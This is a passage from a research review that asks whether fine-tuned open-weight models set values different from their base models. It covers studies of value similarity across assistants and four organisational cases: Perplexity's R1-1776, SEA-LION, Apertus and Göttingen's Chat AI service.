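In the same data, a human respondent lies on average 0.527 from the mean of all respondents. The ten smaller open models with listed results lie 0.75 from it on average. The twelve models the researchers call closed lie further away, with a printed average of 0.984, though the twelve listed figures average 0.95. Individual models range from 0.41 for a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model from Tencent to 1.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

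The label "closed" is misleading because the group includes DeepSeek's model and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which both have public weights. Moving those two to the open group changes the averages to about 0.95 and 0.78, so most of the gap remains. But all ten models originally in the open group have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparison is really between large and small models.

The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types and matched each model to the nearest type. Nine of the twelve large models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, were closest to the rarest type, people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up 10.5% of respondents. Of the ten small models, six were closest to a quieter, more conformist type, three to a type that values authority, and one to the rarest type. Even within Qwen 2.5, the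 smallest version matched one type and the two larger ones another.

The models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI have similar profiles by this test, though no public record shows that either was derived from the other. This is a different kind of concentration from the one that open weights are supposed to relieve. If that similarity is real, a maker who switches from one large base to another may not gain much variety. However, a model can be far from even its nearest human type. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies nearly three times as far from the human mean as an ordinary respondent does, and the closest human type may describe it poorly.

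### The Artificial Hivemind

There is also evidence that models from different developers give similar answers to ordinary open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses about 26,000 real questions, each with many good answers, collected from WildChat, the set of chatbot conversations used in *Value Drifts*. The researchers gave 100 of the questions to more than 70 models, and each model answered each question 50 times. They report detailed results for the 25 strongest or largest models from the main families. They used a program to turn the answers into lists of numbers, then compared the lists using the formula that Laufer and colleagues applied to labels.

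The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked for a description of an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page. For each question, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

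The researchers don't claim to know the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or that one company's training set may include text written by another's model. Their study of ratings points to reward models, the scoring functions developers use in preference optimization, as another possible cause. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared these ratings with the reward models' scores. The reward models matched people less well on answers of similar quality and on answers people disagreed about. A reward model that scores two equally good answers very differently will push the assistant towards one of them. If several companies use similar reward models, their assistants could converge on the same answers without sharing a base model.

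### What the reanalysis disputes

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They read this as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with fifteen newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also reanalysed answers from 43 of the original open-weight models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

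Every clustering method found more than the original two clusters in the new answers, and the two-dimensional plot preserved only 25% to 41% of their variation. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using the embeddings. In the new answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In the original ones, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. Both sets contained one dominant metaphor and a long list of rare ones. Time was also a favourable choice, as one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

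Their second objection is to the baseline. Jo and colleagues raised the same point about exam questions, and it also affects the formula for outcome homogenization. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of only about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same question look very similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to one question with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the reanalysis's threshold for convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

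Each group of 50 answers includes answers from eight models. Eight is between the roughly 22 expected in a random 50 if the models were completely interchangeable and the one expected if each had its own distinct style. Nobody has measured what the number would be for a set of truly varied writers.

The third dispute is about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a way of choosing words that its inventors say increases variety, and it reduced the repetition only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that more general solutions must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's failure proves little about other methods, because a reanalysis of its inventors' own human ratings shows no gain in variety. They then tried five new wordings of the request, a remedy that, unlike training, is open to anyone who writes a prompt. The wordings included asking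 for an unexpected comparison and telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. Each produced more variety than the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons.

The gain was smaller than these percentages suggest. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The new wordings produced more varied text, but it is less clear whether they produced more varied ideas. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

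The wording of *Artificial Hivemind* varies between versions, which may explain some of its disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues. One version describes "two visually prominent regions", warns that answers to different questions are not a matched baseline, and calls training one part of a broader solution. This wording is softer than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote.

Two findings still hold after the reanalysis. The comparison of time to a river dominates the answers of models from many developers, and it is more dominant among the open-weight models than among the newer closed ones, though the two sets were asked slightly different versions of the question. The original pairs of answers also exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues found nearly the same average similarity within single models, 0.805,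 so newer models have not become less repetitive by that measure. Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might often do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

The measure has another weakness as evidence about values. Answers built on ideas as different as a river and a thief still score about 0.7. Essays for and against the death penalty might well score as high, because they would share a subject, vocabulary and format. These similarity scores can show that assistants sound alike, but finding out whether they disagree on a moral question requires identifying the stance each answer takes, as the judging model did in *Value Drifts*.

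Studies of errors avoid this problem because exam questions have right answers. For the same reason, Jo and colleagues' finding that models cluster by origin doesn't show whether related models share opinions.

### Why questionnaires give different answers on different days

Questionnaires can be used to compare models' stances, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten assistants from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They first used a standard questionnaire with 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it important to follow family customs. Each model rated from 1 to 6 how much the person in each portrait resembled the model itself. They then wrote dilemmas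 that set two of Schwartz's ten values against each other, such as one in which an athlete can help a collapsed rival only by giving up a world record. GPT-4o scored the answers, and it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The ranking of values changed between the two tests. In dilemmas, tradition gained importance in all ten models, by 0.78 points on average, and conformity lost importance in nine, by 0.99. The researchers then put the models under pressure by announcing an emergency, forbidding compromise and demanding a choice between two options. Tradition now fell by 0.54 points, conformity rose by 0.33, and security rose in all ten models. A researcher could honestly report that these assistants give tradition a lot of weight, or rather little, depending on the test format.

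The instability arises partly because a model can approve of every portrait on a questionnaire, while a dilemma makes it give something up. The wording of the questionnaire also mattered. The researchers told the models not to reply that an AI has no feelings, and asked them to compare each portrait with the guidelines of their training. The scores therefore partly reflect how a model describes the rules it works under, which may differ from how it acts in a dilemma.

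Forced-choice questions can also distort comparisons, by exaggerating differences between models or hiding them. Suppose one of two sibling models leans 55% towards liberty over security and the other leans 45%. In free text, both would probably write a balanced paragraph, and a reader would see no difference. If each must name one option and the software always takes the likelier word, the first will always choose liberty and the second always security. The format turns a ten-point difference into complete disagreement. It can also hide a large difference, because models with leanings of 55% and 99% would both always choose liberty.

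A model can also give different answers to the same question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 an emoji-prediction task five times each, with settings that allow little randomness, and more than half of the items received inconsistent answers. Emoji prediction is a poor proxy for moral judgment, but the result is still a reason to repeat each question many times before interpreting a difference between a derivative and its base.

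Suppose the share of supportive answers on immigration varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a researcher tests the base model with one wording and the derivative with another, the choice of wording alone will typically produce a gap of about 0.35 (0.25 × √2). Averaging over 20 wordings for each model reduces this to about 0.08. A change in stance of 0.2 would be hard to detect with one wording per model but fairly clear with 20. Using the same 20 wordings for both models would help further if both react to them similarly.

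### Prompts can outweigh weights

Instructions move a model's expressed values further than rewording does. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked models to answer as someone with a stake in the dilemma, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, their answers followed the role in 93 of 100 model-value combinations. The average gap between arguing for a value and arguing against it was 2.46 points on the six-point scale. The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act on a single supreme value, and that value ranked first in all 20 cases. The values tested included power, which GPT-5.2 had ranked ninth and Qwen3-Max last.

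When the researchers asked the models to weigh criticism of a value, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) kept a neutral or favourable rating in all ten models, while stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition lost theirs. The models come from six developers in two countries, so their close agreement is further evidence of similar values without a common base. However, GPT-4o both wrote the questions and scored the answers, which may have hidden real differences.

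Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared prompts with retraining on two small assistants, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used one set of tests to predict the least intensive method that would move each value, then checked the predictions on other data. The predictions were right for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and value, and in five of the six misses a plain prompt turned out to be enough. The main exception was tradition in Qwen, which prompts, reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization all moved so little that the researchers concluded only new pretraining would change it. If that holds for other models, tradition is a rare example of a value that the base developer fixes. The finding rests on one model, and on survey questions that the model may treat differently from a real conversation about family customs.

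An operator can make a closed model argue like a civil-rights activist with an instruction alone, so a fine-tuned model that does the same by default adds little to what a prompt could do. Its values do stay when a user deletes the system prompt, and it does not depend on a developer who might refuse the instruction. A fair comparison of a derivative with its base would therefore test both models under several prompts, including empty and hostile ones.

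### The missing census

The most direct test of the weaker concentration claim, that defaults persist, would be to give the same value test to a large sample of community derivatives. None of these studies does this. The open models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues list individually are developers' own releases, as are the assistants in the dilemma study. Jiang and colleagues chose the leading models of the main families for their detailed results. Wu and colleagues and Kishino and colleagues include derivatives but do not ask value questions. Huang and Cai's comparison of Tülu and Hermes with Meta's own assistant comes closest, but it covers few makers and measures how much models yield to a user.

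The test would be straightforward to design. Researchers would draw fine-tunes at random from Hugging Face and ask each one and its recorded base model the same contested questions in many wordings. They would also test other fine-tunes of the same base and unrelated models of similar ability. Compressed copies of the base would show how much answers change when nobody intended to change them. The result for each family would probably fit one of four patterns.

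| Distance in values from the base | Distance from siblings | Distance from unrelated models | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Large | The base developer's values persist |
| Large | Small | Large | Makers changed the values, but all in the same way |
| Large | Large | Large | Makers set separate values |
| Small | Small | Small | Most models agree, whatever their ancestry |

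The second pattern would suggest that makers rely on the same public training sets, and the third would support the plural layer. The fourth would be expected from the Hivemind results, and would mean that ancestry explains less than either side of the dispute supposes. One family might also show different patterns on different subjects. For example, a model trained on church doctrine could show the third pattern on questions about marriage and the first on questions about debt.

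The earlier estimate of separate value decisions on Hugging Face depended on whether 10% or 30% of fine-tunes had training data that bear on values. With a random sample of 400 fine-tunes, researchers could estimate a share near 10% to within about three percentage points, enough to tell the two apart. Most models in that sample would have hardly any users, so researchers would need a larger sample, or one weighted by downloads, to learn about the models people use most.

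The main obstacle is running the models, not the cost. If each of the 400 models answered the 550 questions from *Value Drifts* five times, they would produce 1.1 million answers, far fewer than the roughly 16 million that Zhang, Chen and colleagues collected. But nobody hosts most derivatives, so a researcher would have to download each one, find out which chat format it expects and work out whether a strange answer reflects its values or a broken file. Many model cards are too short to settle such questions, and Huang and Cai's results depended heavily on the chat format. Some models may not be usable at all. Eleven of those in an older dataset that Wu and colleagues reused had disappeared or no longer ran.

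## Four cases of organisations setting values on open models

Without a census of derivative models, the best record of people deliberately resetting a model's values comes from individual organisations that have described their work or whose models outsiders have tested. The four covered here differ mainly in how much of the model they changed. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained a model on a single subject. AI Singapore, a national research programme, retrains whole models for its region. A group of Swiss public institutions built its own model, and a university computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, runs other people's models unchanged.

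### Perplexity's R1-1776

In early 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics that R1 avoids. It published the weights as R1-1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained R1 further on these prompts. Perplexity chose the topics and decided what a good answer was, and DeepSeek had no say in either.

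Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on 10,030 English prompts selected because R1 censored them, and R1-1776 censored none. The result may not hold in other languages, because R1's censorship varies with language. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

The retraining seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. For 600 of the prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers with answers they got from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 judged which answer in each pair was more accurate, and chose R1's in 58.2% and 62.5% of pairs respectively. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would rarely produce a split more uneven than 54 to 46 across 600 pairs, so the preference is probably real. But these percentages don't measure how often either model was wrong, and a model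 with few errors could still lose most comparisons to one with fewer.

For example, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false and R1's account of his career correct. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training is not a removable filter on a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. This is a reason to expect such side effects.

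Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether R1's or R1-1776's answers were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 picked R1's answers 69.8% of the time, which they take as a sign that R1-1776 may have a bias of its own. But because OpenAI models both supplied the standard and did the judging, the result could mean only that Perplexity's positions differ from OpenAI's. In that case, R1-1776 meets the divergence test more clearly, because it departs from DeepSeek's stock texts without simply adopting the answers of a leading American assistant.

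### Censorship returns in a compressed copy

Perplexity also made a 70-billion-parameter version. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek distilled R1 into it, and Perplexity retrained the result to remove the censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with a program that searches, without a fixed list, for subjects a model refuses to discuss.

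The program gets the model to name sensitive subjects and uses each one to find more. It then has the model write six requests about each subject and try to answer them. If the model declines at least half of them, the program records the subject as refused. Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tülu-3 8B because its safety training data are public, so they could check the results. The program found 30 or 31 of the 36 kinds of request that Tülu had learned to refuse (the paper gives both figures).

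They then ran it on two copies of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model, one stored at 16 bits per weight and the other compressed to 8. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit copy refused. Asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy described the protests and the crackdown, while the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and declined to answer, as R1 does.

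This had already affected customers of Perplexity's paid interface, which showed similar censorship. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the same interface, possibly because they tested after the fix (their paper cites web pages consulted on 23 April) or because they reached the full-size model.

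Rager and colleagues did not trace the cause, but simple rounding could produce such an effect. Suppose a compressed format can store a weight only in steps of 0.01. If DeepSeek's value is 0.500 and Perplexity's retraining raised it to 0.504, both round to 0.50. If the retraining consisted of many such small changes, compression could largely erase it. This is plausible because Kishino and colleagues found that compression typically moves a model about as far as a fine-tune does.

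The finding weakens the case for ignoring quantizations when counting value decisions. Someone who compresses a model makes no value decision, but can unknowingly undo someone else's. Many people download repackaged copies, so the version of a derivative that most of them run may not be the one its maker tested. A maker who wants its values to reach users has to test the compressed copies too.

Rager and colleagues also disagree with Naseh and colleagues about DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Perplexity started from. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues recorded refusals on nearly every Chinese political subject they examined, including Taiwan, human rights and protests. The two teams used different prompts and counted refusals differently, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. Until someone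 resolves the difference, the claim that R1's censorship barely passed to the models distilled from it is less secure than a test on 10,030 prompts suggests.

R1-1776 reaches Perplexity's customers and anyone who downloads the weights, though neither team reports how many people. If DeepSeek stopped publishing models, R1-1776 would still work, and Perplexity could reuse its topics and prompts to retrain another base model. Few others could retrain a model of this size. Naseh and colleagues note that retraining a model of about 700 billion parameters is beyond the budget of academic groups.

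### SEA-LION and its changing bases

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) is part of a S$70 million national programme that Singapore's media and technology regulator launched with AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a Singaporean minister, presents the model as grounded in the region's context, not as a competitor to frontier models. SEA-LION is therefore publicly funded, and a public body decides its purpose.

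SEA-LION has used more base models than any other derivative described here. The team trained its earliest models from scratch, according to 何's article for a Taiwanese business magazine, *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*. It later turned to open models from abroad.

| Version | Base model | Builder of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest models | None | AI Singapore |
| v2.1 | Llama 3 8B | Meta |
| v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Gemma 2 9B | Meta; Google |
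| v4 | Gemma 27B; Qwen3-32B | Google; Alibaba |
| v4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba |
| v4.8 | Nemotron 3, in 30 and 120 billion parameters | Nvidia |

The list of base models is incomplete, and the published accounts conflict in places. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) names one of the older bases as "Llama 2 8B", a size Meta never released, while AI Singapore's own account, *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), gives Llama 3.1 8B. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* adds the Swiss model Apertus.

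The team says it chose its base models for their performance. Ng and colleagues chose Gemma because it did best on multilingual tests, and used Llama to show that their method also worked on a weaker base. The move to Qwen in late 2025 drew more attention. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented it as a break with Meta, though the team had already been using Gemma alongside Llama and continued to do so. *【三里河中国経済観察】中国の「トークン」海外展開、東南アジアの現地語AIモデルを後押し*, a Chinese state news agency's report carried by AFPBB News, says Western models handled the region's languages badly and had named Venezuela as a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

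The same report calls Qwen the project's only official flagship base. That soon became outdated when AI Singapore released models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in September 2026. China didn't publish its draft export rules until October, so they can't explain the addition of Nvidia. None of these accounts attributes any change of base model to a disagreement about values.

### Who writes SEA-LION's training examples

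AI Singapore sets the aims, but much of the material comes from other companies' models. For version 3, Ng and colleagues first trained the base models further on 200 billion tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. They then used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models generated the pairs in Southeast Asian languages, about 5 million in total. The team also collected examples by hand from native speakers, presumably in much smaller numbers.

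*Value Drifts* showed that a model can pick up positions from ordinary instruction data even when nobody intends it. The Southeast Asian examples could therefore have carried Google's and Alibaba's habits into SEA-LION in the region's own languages. Ng and colleagues also merged Meta's original assistant back into their Llama version to recover abilities that the regional training had weakened. Such a merge can also restore some of Meta's value choices.

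Alibaba had a larger part in the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4. TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud gave technical support while AI Singapore contributed regional data and handled evaluation. Alibaba Cloud said the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages. Qwen3-32B had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the regional text added about one token for every 360, though later training can affect behaviour far more than its volume suggests.

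Version 4.8 depends on its supplier in another way. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report, describes a method in which the model, as the student, writes a reply, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point. Training then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing the KL divergence from student to teacher, the measure Kishino and colleagues used to compare released models. Here it is averaged over the student's replies.

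Suppose the answer to a question is a single word, and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂ 2 + 0.2 × log₂(1/3), or about 0.48 bits, and it reaches zero only when their probabilities match. If the question is a matter of opinion, the training moves the student towards the teacher's opinion.

The teacher was a copy of Nvidia's largest Nemotron 3 model, compressed by the software company Red Hat. AI Singapore's developers supplied the prompts and the settings, some of which had the model debate in an assigned persona, and mixed in ordinary examples in the region's languages. They then merged each model with one of Nvidia's releases. Nvidia's choices could therefore affect the models through the base, the teacher and the merge. AI Singapore doesn't need Nvidia's consent to train a model differently,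 but with this recipe it relied on Nvidia's model for much of the judging.

### What SEA-LION's scores measure

AI Singapore measures its models with SEA-HELM, a set of tests it built with native speakers across the region. The 120-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4.8 scored 63.44 overall, compared with 49.30 for the Nvidia model it started from. The Burmese score rose from 4.98 to 31.35 and the Tamil score from 21.83 to 56.35. The smaller version improved less overall, from 46.89 to 51.57. The culture and safety scores are the most relevant to values.

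| Language | Culture: Nemotron 3 Super | Culture: SEA-LION v4.8 | Safety: Nemotron 3 Super | Safety: SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 53.07 | 71.72 | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 48.82 | 67.85 | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 41.47 | 54.88 | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 18.81 | 47.47 | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 50.18 | 61.99 | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 35.49 | 50.84 | 47.42 | 47.50 |

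The culture scores rose in all seven languages. Most of them come from a test of whether a model can recognise how culturally specific things relate to one another, which is closer to knowledge than to opinion. The Filipino score also includes KALAHI, in which a model must respond to everyday situations, written with the help of Filipino speakers, in a way that people in the Philippines would find appropriate. This is closer to a test of values, because the model scores well by acting as a particular community expects, although another language model grades the answers.

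The safety scores measure whether a model recognises prompts and replies that would be inappropriate in the region. They rose sharply in Tamil and fell in Filipino and Indonesian. The smaller model did worse than Nvidia's original in Indonesian, Malay and Thai. Regional training therefore did not improve this ability in every language.

None of the tests measures a model's positions on contested questions, so a higher score on culture does not show that those positions changed. A model can correctly describe how a Thai family expects a daughter to behave and still give its base developer's view of whether she should behave that way. Researchers could test positions separately by putting the questions from *Value Drifts* to SEA-LION and to Nvidia's model in Thai, Tamil and English.

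Some inherited choices are easier to see, such as the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model to read. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many pieces as the tokenizer of an earlier SEA-LION model. The same document therefore takes up about five times as much of the model's context window. The developers considered extending the vocabulary but postponed it because they would also have had to change the weights that read and write the pieces. Nvidia probably didn't intend to disadvantage Tamil, but its choice remains in a model that a government funded partly to serve Tamil speakers.

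### Who uses SEA-LION, and what a change of supplier costs

The Indonesian company GoTo has adopted SEA-LION, according to iTnews' *Singapore to invest over $1.1 billion in public AI research*, and 何 reports that developers in Indonesia and Thailand have built their own models on it. SEA-LION is itself a derivative, but AI Singapore is now in a position like that of a base developer towards these models. The Qwen version can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*. This removes one obstacle to use but doesn't show how many people have adopted it.

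SEA-LION has already faced the persistence test, because the programme has moved between base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia and continued each time. The cost of a move is modest for a state. For the 120-billion-parameter version of v4.8, further pretraining took 32 graphics chips for about 187 hours, and post-training took 112 chips for 24 hours. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the total of about 8,700 chip-hours would cost about $26,000. This excludes staff, data and failed attempts, which probably cost much more.

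Leslie Teo, who leads the project, told 何 that the bigger benefit is the staff it has trained. He said that in the worst case they could build a model from scratch again, so they could tell a supplier who charges too much "thank you, goodbye". This is credible for a small model, but training one as strong as Nemotron 3 from scratch would be a far larger undertaking.

Teo also describes SEA-HELM as a way to influence companies that AI Singapore doesn't control. He argues that a public ranking gives Google, Anthropic and Alibaba a reason to improve their models for the region. This is some evidence of the mutual adjustment that the common-rules test requires, since competing builders respond to a standard that none of them wrote. But they mostly adjust language ability and cultural knowledge, and the ranking gives them no reason to let Thai and Indonesian users have models with different opinions.

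None of this shows that any values survived the changes of base model. AI Singapore kept its data, tests and purpose, but the same training can move one base much further than another, as the experiments with Llama and Qwen showed. A Thai user who moved from version 3 to version 4.8 could have seen different positions on religion or gambling without anyone at AI Singapore choosing the change.

### Apertus, a public model without a foreign base

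Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The project's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes pretraining from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text non-English. The developers published the weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and data preparation scripts.

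Several of the project's value choices concern pretraining. The developers used only openly available text and excluded sites whose owners had opted out of automated crawling, even if the text was collected before they opted out. They also filtered out personal information and toxic material. During training, they left a small share of the words out of the training loss to keep the model from learning to recite long passages word for word.

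A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model cannot change these choices. Fine-tuning could teach a Llama derivative to refuse to reproduce a novel, but it could not undo Meta's decision about whether to train on that novel. A community that objects to how a base developer gathered its text has to train its own base model or find a developer who shares its principles, so diversity in this kind of value depends entirely on having base developers who make different choices.

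The Swiss developers also wrote the Swiss AI Charter, which describes how the assistant should behave. It draws on principles they associate with Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. In the final stage of post-training, a language model scored answers to controversial questions against the charter, and training favoured the high-scoring answers. The public institutions therefore chose the target values, but the outcome also depended on how the judging model interpreted words such as "neutrality".

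Publishing a charter doesn't establish that the model follows it. The direct test would be to ask the model the same contested questions before and after the charter stage, and to ask them of a model trained without that stage. Huang and Cai's results suggest that even a developer who controls every stage can introduce a disposition unrelated to its declared principles, since the 8-billion-parameter Apertus became more willing to give way to users during supervised fine-tuning.

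Apertus has no upstream base model, so it doesn't depend on a company continuing to supply one. The project relies on Swiss public funds and a supercomputer built with Nvidia's chips. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers the model to business customers, and anyone may download it. GovInsider mentions Apertus as a foundation for SEA-LION, which is a sign that other public programmes can build on it. A Singaporean derivative would still inherit Apertus's defaults, but its developers and users could find out more about them because the builder of Apertus has published its data rules and value principles.

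### Local models at a German university centre

The University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, a research organisation, share a computing centre called the GWDG. Its Chat AI service offers researchers and students open-weight models that run on the centre's own machines. Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in detail in *Chat AI* and have published its source code, so it is better documented than most local installations.

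The service's written commitments are about data. The centre promises to keep users' conversations private and not to store them without consent. The service's design supports this promise. The models run on the centre's supercomputer, partly in gaps between scientific jobs, and users reach them through a separate web server. A restricted connection between the two limits what an intruder who took over the web server could do to the supercomputer.

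In this case a local institution decided one value, privacy. A researcher can use the service on patient interviews without sending them to a company abroad. But the institution's rules do not change the model's weights, so if the researcher asks for an assessment of assisted dying, the answer reflects whatever the model's developer trained into it. Because the centre uses the developer's values unchanged, it is a free-rider on values in the terms of *Fine-Tuning Games*.

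The centre exerts influence through its choice of which models to offer. Early versions included models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, so a user could put the same question to several companies' models. This may add little variety, because leading models tend to give similar answers. If one of those companies stopped releasing weights, the centre could keep the copy it had and add a model from another company. It has no value training to redo, so it could change suppliers more easily than the other three organisations, though it also has the least work of its own to preserve.

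Hospitals and governments often have stronger reasons than a university to set rules on what an assistant may say. They can do this without modifying the model, by giving it instructions, restricting it to a list of permitted sources or filtering its answers. The tests of role instructions showed that a prompt can greatly change the values a model expresses. An organisation can therefore set an assistant's values without any repository recording it, and a survey of derivatives would miss it.

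### The cases against the five tests

| Test | R1-1776 | SEA-LION | Apertus | Chat AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Perplexity reset one subject without DeepSeek's consent | AI Singapore sets the aims; suppliers' models provide bases, teachers and many examples | Full control of pretraining and post-training | Free to retrain the models, but runs them unchanged |
| Divergence | Strong on censored topics; lost in one compressed copy | Higher culture scores; positions on contested questions unmeasured | Published principles; their effect on positions not established | None from the weights |
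| Reach | Perplexity's customers and downloaders, number unknown | GoTo; further models in Indonesia and Thailand | Swisscom's business customers; a base for some SEA-LION models | Researchers and students |
| Persistence | The copy keeps running; full-size retraining is costly | The programme has changed supplier several times; survival of values untested | No base supplier; relies on public funds and Nvidia's chips | Can replace one open model with another |
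| Common rules | Little evidence | A shared regional test that outside builders try to pass | Published data rules and a charter that others could adopt | Terms that bind only its own service |

R1-1776 has the best evidence of changed values, though only on one subject, and SEA-LION has the best evidence of surviving a change of supplier. No case has strong evidence on all the tests the plural-layer claim must meet.

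Case reports also don't show how common such organisations are. These four are known because a company announced a product, a government funded a programme or researchers wrote a paper, and all four organisations have far more money and staff than a typical maker of derivatives. Failures are mostly missing, since a company that ruined a model while trying to change its politics would have little reason to publish the weights. Much of the information on SEA-LION also comes from interested parties, including AI Singapore, Alibaba and a Chinese state news agency.

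Most derivatives leave no record of a decision about values, because their descriptions are missing or automatically generated. A model retrained to reflect a religious tradition and uploaded without explanation would look the same in the records as one made to try out a training tool, and reading more case reports would not tell them apart.
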